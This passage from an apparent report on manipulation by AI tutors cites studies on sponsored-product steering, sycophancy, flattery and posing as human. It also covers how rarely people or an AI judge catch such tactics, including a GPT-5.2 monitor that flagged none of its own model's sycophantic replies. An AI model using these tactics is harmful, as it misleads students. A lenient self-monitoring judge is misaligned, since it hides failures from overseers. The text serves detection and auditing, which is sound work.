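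The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Putting sponsored books first in a chat made little difference, so most of the effect must come from the instruction to persuade. The labels helped people see the promotion but didn't significantly reduce how often they chose a sponsored book. A tutor with similar instructions might recommend its owner's paid revision guide whenever a student struggled.

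None of this shows that school tutors do such things. But advertising has reached general chatbots, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost versions. A separate ad is easier to recognise than a recommendation within an explanation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short extra request from the user removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models it tested, but a student would have to suspect bias before thinking to make that request.

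### Would students or software notice?

Children can spot simple emotional manipulation. In *Mind the Dark* (2025), students recognised it in streaming services' emails that used sad emojis to plead with customers not to cancel, and older children were better at this than younger ones. But a tutor's misplaced praise is much less obvious than a sad emoji.

Adults often fail to flag manipulation by chatbots. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, including flattery and pretending to have human experiences. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. When the chatbot was sycophantic, participants flagged only 4% of the messages and followed its recommendation 77% of the time, the highest rate for any tactic.

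Some participants also had a separate program that warned them when it detected a manipulative tactic. These warnings cut the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Participants who also had to write a response to each warning followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from having no warnings. Explaining the tactics beforehand had no significant effect either. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect modest benefits. Still, warning students when a tactic is detected seems more promising than teaching them about manipulation at the start of term.

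An automated monitor may miss an AI tutor's sycophancy. When Kasneci and Kasneci used GPT-5.2 as a judge, it flagged none of the 322 replies in which GPT-5.2 itself had been sycophantic. It also flagged only 5.3% of Claude's replies, compared with a final rate of 14.0%, so it seems to have been too lenient in general. A company that relied on GPT-5.2 to monitor tutoring by the same model would have reported no sycophancy. Schools' existing alerts wouldn't catch it either, because products such as Khanmigo base them on students' conduct and safety.

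### Looking across weeks and students

Where a school should look for manipulation depends on its source. An instruction to pose as human is in the operator's prompt, so a school can ask to read the prompt before buying the product. Sycophancy from training won't appear in the prompt, so the school or vendor has to test for it. The contract may reveal more about commercial steering than the chats do, especially if the vendor earns money from products the tutor can recommend.

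Other kinds show up only as a pattern, and someone has to decide in advance what to count.

| Kind of manipulation | What could reveal it |
| --- | --- |
| Agreement with wrong answers | How often the tutor changes its verdict after a student pushes back without a new reason |
| Emotional pressure | What the tutor writes after a student says goodbye, and whether sessions get longer over several weeks |
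| Posing as human | The answer to "are you a real person?", asked in several ways |
| Slant on contested topics | Which side the suggested arguments favour, across many students |
| Commercial steering | Which products the tutor names, and how often, across the school |

Detecting these patterns can require a lot of data. Suppose a tutor should favour each side of a debate equally often but favours one side in 60% of conversations. An auditor would need about 200 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance. That is about seven classes of 30 students, with one conversation per student. A teacher who saw only one class could easily attribute the imbalance to chance. A district or vendor could pool conversations across classes, or test the tutor by having simulated students with opposite views ask it the same question.

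To spot a pattern across one student's chats, a reviewer needs to know which conversations belong to that student. The tutors who reviewed logs from the university statistics course couldn't have noticed a student coming back every night for reassurance, because the logs were anonymous, though they could have counted how often the AI gave in to students.
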